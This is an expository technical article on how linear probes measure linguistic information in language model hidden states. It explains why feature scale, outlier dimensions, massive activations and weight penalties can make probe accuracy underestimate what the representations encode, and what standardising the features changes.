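# Why linear probes can underestimate the linguistic information in neural representations, and what feature normalisation changes

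## What a linear probe measures and why its score stands for linguistic knowledge

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what they encode. In language models, researchers usually probe for linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, its tense, or whether a sentence is grammatical. When the probe predicts a property well on text outside its training set, they conclude that the network has learned something about that property, and they treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of how much. But accuracy also depends on how they trained the probe and on the numerical scale of the activations, so a low score can mean that the probe missed information the network holds.

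A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and each coordinate of that vector is a feature. BERT Base, a much-studied model from 2018, has 12 layers and 768 features in each hidden state; the more recent Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 features. The features have no labels such as "noun" or "past tense", so researchers need a tool to tell whether a hidden state encodes a property, and the most common one is the probe.

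### One experiment, step by step

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's survey of the method, describes the set-up as two functions. The original model f maps a text x to an output, producing hidden states f_l(x) at each layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. Researchers train f first, then keep it fixed while they train g.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) give a clean example in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They froze the weights of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account, so the experiment could not teach it about parts of speech. They then ran ELMo on the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and kept each word's first-layer hidden state together with its tag. About 40,000 sentences served as training data.

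The probe then computes one score for each tag. For tag k it multiplies every feature of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant: s_k = w_k · h + b_k. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k | h) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

In matrix form, the probe is softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct tag | h) over the training words. The trained probe then assigns the most probable tag to each word in sentences kept out of the training set. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2% of these words correctly.

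Studies differ in how they train the probe. Hewitt and Liang let an optimiser take up to 100,000 small steps and by default put no limit on the weights. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used ridge regression, which has an exact solution, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the hidden states and Y the labels. The λ term is a weight penalty, which discourages large probe weights, and they set λ to 0.01. These choices matter because, as Belinkov points out, the measured performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model under study.

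### From a score to a claim about the model

A linear probe's success is credited to the model because a linear classifier can only weigh features and add them up. It cannot, for example, detect that exactly one of two features is high, which a small neural network with a single hidden layer can learn to do. So if a weighted sum can separate nouns from verbs, the model must already have arranged its hidden states in a way that keeps them apart. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) states that if the probe succeeds, the representations encode the linguistic knowledge. More precisely, success shows that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that some linear classifier can recover it, whether or not the model uses it.

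In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe with a weight penalty to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe generalised to benchmarks of human grammaticality judgments, where it did better than the probabilities that the models themselves assign to sentences. With Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained only on English ranked an acceptable Swedish sentence above an unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that language models acquire, to some extent, an implicit distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, contrary to the claim in linguistics that such a distinction is foreign to them.

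Researchers also take a probe's low accuracy as evidence that a representation lacks the information being probed for. Belinkov collects examples from the early literature, including a 2018 statement by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues made the same point more cautiously in 2017, adding that the information might be there but not in a useful form.

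Researchers who treat probe accuracy as an amount of knowledge can compare that amount across layers and stages of training. Li and Subramani probed each layer of 25 models in six languages for a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) and for its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the inflected form. In BERT Base, accuracy on inflection starts at 93.4%, peaks at 97.7% halfway through the layers and ends at 95.1%, while accuracy on the lexeme falls from 85.8% to 50.7%. They take this as evidence that models keep inflection available throughout but lose word identity in deeper layers. They also probed checkpoints from the pretraining of two models and found that inflection could be decoded almost from the start.

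The differences in accuracy behind such comparisons can be small. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compares stages of post-training by probing for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 12, accuracy gains for its three training variants range from 1.12 to 1.23 percentage points. A one-point artefact of probe training would be about as large as these gains.

The Holmes benchmark shows how widely the field relies on this reading. For *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues searched 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 studies that probe language models for linguistic phenomena, 74% of which trained classifiers on internal representations. Together the studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. Waldis and colleagues therefore built a common test of 208 datasets, covering morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning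 and discourse, and applied it to 59 models. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, repeated the training with five random seeds, and took the score as an approximation of the model's "linguistic competence". They ranked the models by how often each one beat the others.

Among models of up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a token, win 52% of their comparisons, while decoders, which use only the preceding words, win 21%. On common part-of-speech tokens, even a decoder with 70 billion parameters does not match encoders hundreds of times smaller. Waldis and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the decoders' lack of right-hand context. But the comparison assumes that a linear probe extracts information equally well from the last layer of every model.

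### When the probe learns the task

A high score can mislead because the probe itself learns from training data. With 45 tags and ELMo's 1,024 features, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, enough to store a lot of information from that data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes, for example, that a probe could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb" without using any syntactic information the model encodes.

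Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the tags' usual frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word in the corpus. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

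| Probe and hidden states | Accuracy on part of speech | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

In Hewitt and Liang's results, a probe with a hidden layer scores a tenth of a point higher than a linear probe on the real task but memorises far more, which is the best empirical argument for keeping probes linear. The results also show that ELMo's layer 1 gives higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, probably because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

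Selectivity remains the standard safeguard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. Waldis and colleagues report an average selectivity of 0.31 across Holmes, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. Belinkov notes, however, that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that memorising is part of knowing a language, and ask why a probe should be penalised for it.

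### When the probe misses what is there

Selectivity does not help interpret a low score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that control tasks address whether a positive finding is trustworthy, but not when a null finding is meaningful. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result does little to prove that a property is missing, because it establishes only that no linear classifier can recover the property from that point in the network. Even that conclusion is too strong, because a low score shows only that the linear classifier found by one training procedure did not recover the property, and a better linear classifier may exist.

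The usual remedies for memorisation can make this worse because they restrict the probe. Hewitt and Liang raised the selectivity of their linear probe from 26.0 to 33.0 by limiting the rank of its weight matrix to 10. The limit lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also found that a suitable weight penalty could make other probes more selective. But part of speech is an easy property with plenty of training data, and a restriction that prevents memorising could also prevent a probe from detecting a weaker signal. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained probes in more than 10,000 configurations for *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They found that a small weight penalty helped, but that stopping training before about 24,000 steps could harm the quality of the probe.

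### Two meanings of "information"

Whether a probe has underestimated anything depends on what it was supposed to estimate. Pimentel and colleagues propose mutual information. Write T for the property and R for the hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

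I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A real probe is not an ideal observer. Zhu and Rudzicz write its cross-entropy loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones and is never negative. The equation holds both failures. A low loss can come from rich hidden states or from a probe that has fitted the task closely, and a high loss can come from poor hidden states or from a probe that fits badly. Rearranged, H(T) minus the loss equals I(T; R) minus KL, so on average a probe can only underestimate mutual information.

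Pimentel and colleagues found this shortfall in their own experiments. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes on multilingual BERT, none restricted to a linear function, and kept the best. For English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe left 0.23 bits unexplained. For Basque, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits unexplained, while a probe on fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector regardless of context, left only 0.29. BERT's true figure cannot be higher than fastText's, because BERT's hidden state determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the anomaly to the difficulty of fitting probes on finite data. BERT's hidden states contained the information, but even the best probe did not extract all of it.

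But mutual information is a poor guide for comparing models. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if BERT gives different sentences different hidden states, as it almost certainly does, those states contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. The same is true of every layer that keeps sentences distinct. By this measure BERT's processing adds nothing, so researchers who compare layers are clearly interested in something other than mutual information.

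Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a better candidate. Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use none of it. They therefore fix a family V of functions that the observer may use, and replace the ideal observer with the best member of that family:

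H_V(T | R) = the lowest expected value of −log f[R](T) over all f in V

Usable information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the counterpart of H_V(T | R) for an observer who sees no hidden state. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase usable information. Decryption does this, and so do the layers of a language model when they make part of speech easier to extract.

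*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a probe scored by cross-entropy estimates usable information, or V-information, where V is the set of functions softmax(Wh + b). Accuracy is a coarser proxy because it measures only whether the probe ranked the correct tag first, not how much probability it gave that tag.

The definition refers to the best function in V, but training returns whichever function the optimiser has reached when it stops. V can also exclude some linear functions. In one of their worked examples, Xu and colleagues allow only linear functions whose weights and constants have a combined length of at most 1. A weight penalty is a softer limit of the same kind. Under such a limit, a feature with small values may need a larger weight than the probe can use, so rescaling the features can change a probe's score without adding information to the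 hidden states.

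## Why features inside language models differ so much in scale

A raw probe receives each hidden state as the network produced it. If one feature takes values in the hundreds and another varies by a few hundredths, the probe has to find weights that work for both scales.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In most current models, a normalisation step before each block divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. A small weight can therefore shrink a large feature before the block uses it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the block's computation then depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its size, and that a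 feature can grow very large with little harm. Probing studies usually copy the hidden state before this step. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained linear probes directly on raw activations, even though the variance of individual features can differ substantially between layers.

### Uneven features in BERT and RoBERTa

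BERT and its successor RoBERTa place a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. In *IsoBN*, Zhou, Lin and Ren (2021) computed the standard deviation of each feature of this vector in both models, using the training sentences of four language-understanding datasets.

On MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases, the standard deviations of features in BERT Base ranged from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. This range overstates the problem for a probe, because features at the bottom of it are practically constant. RoBERTa Large is a more useful guide. Its standard deviations were usually between 0.01 and 1, which is still a 10,000-fold difference in variance.

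Zhou and colleagues also found that many features are highly correlated. BERT's vectors contained several large clusters of these features, and RoBERTa's tended to contain a single very large one. A signal that many features share therefore has more weight in the vector than any one feature's variance suggests.

In BERT, part of the unevenness comes from the normalisation layers. BERT normalises after each block, so its hidden states are the output of a layer that multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. *BERT Busters* (2021) uses these scales and offsets to find outlier dimensions, which are features whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. It counts a feature as an outlier if its scale and offset both lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Four of the six BERT-like models examined had such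 features by this rule, and the other two had them under slightly looser rules.

### Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity

The best-known demonstration of what outlier dimensions can do to an analysis concerns cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is a sum in which each term is one feature's contribution. Earlier work had found that any two tokens in the later layers look very similar by this measure, as if all hidden states lay in a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used the individual terms to trace this effect to a few features. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 features, and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from each layer. In the final layer of XLNet, feature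 667 has a mean of 180, while the other features have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large mean could be harmless. A feature that was always close to 180 would raise every similarity score by about the same amount, and differences between scores would still reflect the other 767 features. So they also removed the largest contributors, recomputed the scores, and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original scores that the new ones explained.

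| Model and layer | Share of average similarity from the top feature | r² after removing one feature | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the later layers of all four language models, between one and five features control both the average similarity between tokens and its variation. Removing just one feature from BERT's layer 11 produces token similarities that are almost unrelated to the original ones. The older word vectors and most of the models' early layers do not have this problem.

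Timkey and van Schijndel then checked whether the network depends on these features as heavily as cosine similarity does. In each of the last four layers, they set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. The features that dominate cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions. The mismatch was smallest in BERT's final layer and extreme in GPT-2 and XLNet, where removing the dominant features barely changed the predictions. The dominant features mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the input.

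Timkey and van Schijndel also compared the models with four datasets of human ratings of how similar or related word pairs are. With raw hidden states, agreement with people fell sharply in the final layers, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a loss of word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel then standardised the features by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a corpus. Agreement improved in almost every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT, and the later layers matched people about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions still had very high variance.

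This study tests similarity measures rather than probes. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so a feature with large values dominates it, whereas a linear probe learns a weight for every feature and can give an outlier dimension a small one. The study does show, however, that the final layers still hold information about word meaning that a scale-sensitive method can miss.

Many language models use their outlier dimensions to make predictions, so these dimensions are not noise. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them to how often tokens occur, and reports that disabling them greatly reduces the performance of BERT-like models on language tasks. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 features with extreme values for at least half of all inputs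 in the last layer of eight more recent models. Setting these features to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B. Zeroing the same number of random features changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of common words such as "the" and "in". OPT 13B and Gemma 9B were exceptions and lost less than half a point of accuracy. Disabling outlier dimensions also had little effect on GPT-2 and XLNet in the earlier study.

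Outlier dimensions can even encode the answer to a task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that after ALBERT, GPT-2 and two small Pythia models were trained further on a task, a simple threshold on one outlier dimension performed it almost as well as the full model. The size of a feature is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

### Growth from layer to layer

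Scale also changes with depth. Each block adds its output to the hidden state it received, and this running sum is known as the residual stream. If F is a block's computation, the update is

h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why such a sum tends to grow. Suppose every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length after L layers is then L, so the typical length is about √L. To change the hidden state noticeably, a later layer has to add a vector of similar size, so the layer outputs grow too. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that the hidden state grows by default unless each update systematically points against it.

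Hidden states grow much more in some models than in others. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3 8B and only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B over the layers it examined. Design choices can change the amount of growth even when the training text stays the same. Comparing models with 1.3 billion parameters, *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes a design whose hidden states ended with 4 times the variance of the standard design and 14 times that of a design meant to limit growth.

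Growth of this kind can enlarge all features together without changing their relative scales. It still matters when researchers probe every layer with the same weight penalty and learning rate, because the inputs differ in size between layers.

### Very large values at particular tokens

The most extreme values in current models, which researchers call massive activations, occur in a few features at a few tokens. A common definition requires a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median size of the features in the same hidden state.

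In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 text samples through 27 versions of open models. Of the 24 versions in their main comparison, 20 met that definition.

| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same hidden state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
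| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 180 |

Larger models in the same family usually had larger peaks, but the peaks differed much more between families. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell steeply in Qwen3.5. Chen and colleagues make no claim about causes, since the models differ in many ways.

Four other papers from 2026 do address the causes. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models add the extreme values. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first. A probe on a middle layer can therefore receive far larger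 values than one on the first or last.

The source is usually a feed-forward block. For an affected feature k, Sun and colleagues approximate the block's output as

output_k ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large constant. An input that points along s produces an enormous output, and the square makes the effect grow quickly. The first token in a text nearly always triggers it. That token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same fixed transformation to it whatever the text, and this moves it towards s. When the researchers placed each item of a model's vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of items produced massive activations in all seven models tested. Full stops and line breaks can do so too.

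Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. The formula depends on an assumption about the block's internal gate that held approximately in only one of the six models they examined. They argue that a single input feature acts as the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B this is feature 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one random sequence, where every other feature was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random inputs, a large value in feature 894 produced massive activations, but the same value in two other features did not. In both accounts, massive activations start in an early feed-forward block, and the output grows with the square of the trigger. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, from which they spread through the residual stream.

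Training settings strongly affect how large feature values become. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. The standard model's values peaked at 3,818. Without weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, the peak rose to 12,275. With a different arrangement of normalisation layers, it fell to 92. The model with rearranged layers predicted text slightly better than the standard one, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1 (lower is better). The peak values in a probe's input can therefore differ by a factor of about 40 between two models of almost equal quality.

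McClendon and colleagues confirmed the role of weight decay by continuing training from a point near the peak. The general scale of the activations kept rising without weight decay and fell with it. They also compared three versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest features were different in every version, which is good evidence that which features become massive depends on chance. Their explanation for why large values form at all is that the normalisation step weakens the training signal flowing back to a token in proportion to the token's size. This would protect the first token, which otherwise receives strong signals from all later ones.

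A feature's variance matters more to a probe than its size, because the probe's constant term can absorb a fixed offset. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that massive activations stay roughly the same from one input to the next, and so add little variance even where they account for most of the vector's length. But this holds only when the probe's dataset doesn't mix tokens that have these activations with tokens that don't. If a feature is 1,000 at the first token of each sentence and close to 0 elsewhere, and one token in 20 comes first, its standard deviation over the whole dataset is about 218. Nearly all of that variance reflects position, and it almost disappears if the first tokens are left out.

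Li and Subramani report that values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B reached about 8,000 in their probing data, while those in Llama 3 8B stayed around 30 to 40. The choice of tokens may explain this difference. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B at the first token position, which a sample of words from inside sentences could easily exclude.

Ordinary tokens also differ in scale. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the length of hidden states in seven models. In Llama and Qwen models, lengths were fairly similar across texts in the middle and later layers, except for the first token. In Gemma 2 9B, they varied much more in most layers, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the model's additional normalisation after each block.

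### Useful information with little variance

These differences in scale affect probing because the properties that interest linguists do not always produce large variations in the hidden states. There is experimental evidence that a network can learn a property perfectly and still represent it with very little variance.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to output two unrelated properties of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. After training, the network output both properties correctly for every list in a test set.

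Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then calculated, in *Representation biases*, how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained. The easy property explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. Both properties were linearly decodable from this layer because the network's final step is itself a linear classifier. But a plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy property.

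Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in many ways. It can combine the four inputs through various intermediate steps, which spreads the variance over patterns that do not align with the final answer. When the researchers counted all these patterns and also trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

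In these networks, the hard property accounts for little of the variance, but it is not necessarily encoded in a few small features. Most individual features responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. Rescaling each feature on its own would not separate the two properties.

This setting used artificial inputs and properties that the researchers made independent of each other. They found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and on some controlled language and vision tasks, but some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or reversed the biases. The experiments show that variance can be a poor measure of how well a network has learned something, but we cannot infer from them how much variance tense or number has in a model such as Llama.

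Evidence from real language models is less direct. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly variance spreads over the directions of the hidden states. In all eight models they tested, variance was most concentrated in the middle layers. Li and Subramani counted the directions needed to account for up to 95% of the variance. Very few were enough in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and these layers also contained outlier dimensions with unusually large values. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, the number declined more smoothly.

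Li and Subramani's probes still recovered a word's inflection with high accuracy from the middle layers, where a few directions dominate. Dominant directions therefore do not always prevent a linear probe from recovering a property. But Li and Subramani computed their probe's weights exactly, with a small penalty, so their result does not cover probes trained step by step or with a heavier penalty.

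## How probe training turns small feature scale into lost accuracy

Standardising hidden states cannot add information to them. It replaces each feature x_i with

x̃_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i is the feature's mean and σ_i its standard deviation. Unless a feature is constant, anyone who knows these two numbers can undo the step, so mutual information stays the same.

Standardising doesn't give a linear probe any new boundaries to choose from either. Suppose a raw probe computes the score Σ w_i x_i + b. A probe on standardised features can use the weights and constant

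w̃_i = σ_i w_i and b̃ = b + Σ w_i μ_i

The standardised probe's score is then Σ σ_i w_i (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i + b + Σ w_i μ_i, which simplifies to Σ w_i x_i + b, the raw probe's score. The conversion also works in reverse, with w_i = w̃_i/σ_i. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes the reverse conversion in its account of a standard R function for ridge regression, which standardises the features, fits the weights and then converts them to the original scale.

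Both probes can draw the same boundaries. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* makes the same observation about its probes, but gives a different reason for standardising: uneven variances can make the probe harder to optimise.

If standardising raises accuracy, training must have found different weights. Under the conversion formula, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a raw weight 100 times as large as its standardised weight. A weight penalty pushes such a large weight towards zero, and a short training run may end before the probe reaches it.

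### Training without a penalty or a time limit

A least-squares probe codes two classes as +1 and −1, minimises the average squared error, and classifies new examples by the sign of the score. Harris (2019), in *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory*, proves that rescaling the features does not change the probe's predictions if the training examples vary in every direction. The error depends only on the scores, and the probe can produce the same scores from the rescaled features. If only one set of weights reaches the lowest error, training on either version gives the same boundary.

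This condition fails when there are more features than examples, which can easily happen with 4,096 features. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training labels perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the shortest one. Which vector is shortest depends on how the features are scaled.

Small feature scale can lower a probe's accuracy even without a weight penalty or early stopping. Suppose a signal feature always equals 0.01 times the label, and a nuisance feature unrelated to the label has a standard deviation of 10. The training set has one example from each class, and the nuisance feature happens to be 10 for the positive example and −10 for the negative one. The smallest weight vector that fits both labels gives the nuisance feature 1,000 times the weight of the signal feature, so the probe gets only 50% of new examples right. Standardising makes both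 features 1 for the positive training example and −1 for the negative one. The probe then weights them equally and gets 84% of new examples right.

Most probes use logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, and there the geometry matters even when examples outnumber features. If a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights grow without end and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin boundary. This is the solution of

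minimise Σ w_i² subject to y_n (w · x_n) ≥ 1 for every training example n

where y_n is the label. Substituting the conversion formula shows what standardising does. Leaving the constant term aside, the standardised probe minimises Σ σ_i² w_i² under the same constraints. A large weight on a feature that barely varies now costs little, so the two probes can settle on different boundaries, both perfect on the training set and unequal on new data.

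Few probes reach this limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. They also note that a different optimiser can lead to a different boundary. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), training with Adam, the optimiser that Hewitt and Liang used, on the full dataset at each step leads to the largest margin attainable when no single weight may exceed a fixed size. In the two-example case, Adam would give the raw features equal weights, so the nuisance feature would still contribute a thousand times more to the score and accuracy would stay at about 50%.

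That result leaves out ε, a small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that with ε included, Adam first approaches the boundary described above and moves towards the ordinary maximum-margin boundary only much later. This late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, even though training accuracy has already reached 100%. Batch size also matters. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step ended closer to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary than full-batch Adam did. It is therefore hard to predict which boundary an ordinary probe will approach, but both boundaries depend on feature scale.

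### What a weight penalty does to a small feature

Harris uses the smallest possible case to show that ridge regression, unlike plain least squares, depends on scale. Take one training example with a single feature equal to b and a label of 1. With a penalty of λ, the ridge weight is

w = b / (b² + λ)

The prediction is wb = b²/(b² + λ). Without the penalty (λ = 0), it would be 1 for any nonzero b. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.99 if b is 1, but only 0.0099 if b is 0.01.

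The same thing happens in every direction of a larger dataset. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Choose the axes so that the features are uncorrelated, and consider a direction with variance s² whose covariance with the label is c. Least squares gives it a weight of c/s², and ridge gives it c/(s² + λ). The fraction that survives is

s² / (s² + λ)

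Ridge regression keeps almost all the weight on directions whose variance is far above λ and removes almost all of it from directions whose variance is far below λ. Harris shows that rotating the hidden states does not affect ridge regression, so the variances along these directions matter even when no single feature lines up with any of the directions.

Shrinkage doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If the penalty halves every weight and the classes are balanced, all the scores halve and their signs stay the same. Accuracy falls when the penalty shrinks the signal more than the noise, because the noise can then determine the sign. Shrinkage can also reduce accuracy when the classes are unbalanced, because researchers typically leave the constant term out of the penalty (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). If the weights shrink and the constants do not, the probe predicts the most common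 class more often. In part-of-speech tagging, this would lower accuracy on rare tags first.

Penalising weights in this way helps when data is limited, because the weight on a low-variance direction is then hard to estimate reliably. Hastie simulates a regression with 100 examples and 54 features in which the unpenalised weights are far from their true values. A moderate penalty brings them much closer and improves predictions.

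Hastie also gives a Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, in which the true weights are assumed to come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread for every feature. A weight of 100 is then as implausible for a feature that varies by 0.01 as for one that varies by 10. Penalising standardised weights instead assumes that the typical contribution to the score, σ_i w_i, has the same spread for every feature.

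Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but the penalty works in a similar way. *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, trains probes by minimising

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i x_i · β)) + (λ/2p) ‖β‖²

where n is the number of examples, p the number of features and β the weights. Near zero, the logistic loss curves less than the squared loss, so the data offer less resistance to the penalty along each direction.

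A reported λ can be misleading because studies scale it differently. RAPTOR divides λ by the number of features, while other studies add λ to a sum over all examples. Li and Subramani did the latter with λ = 0.01. With 10,000 training words, that is a penalty of one millionth per example, and by the formula, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would keep 99% of its weight. This light penalty may be why inflection could still be decoded with their probes from layers in which a few directions dominate the variance.

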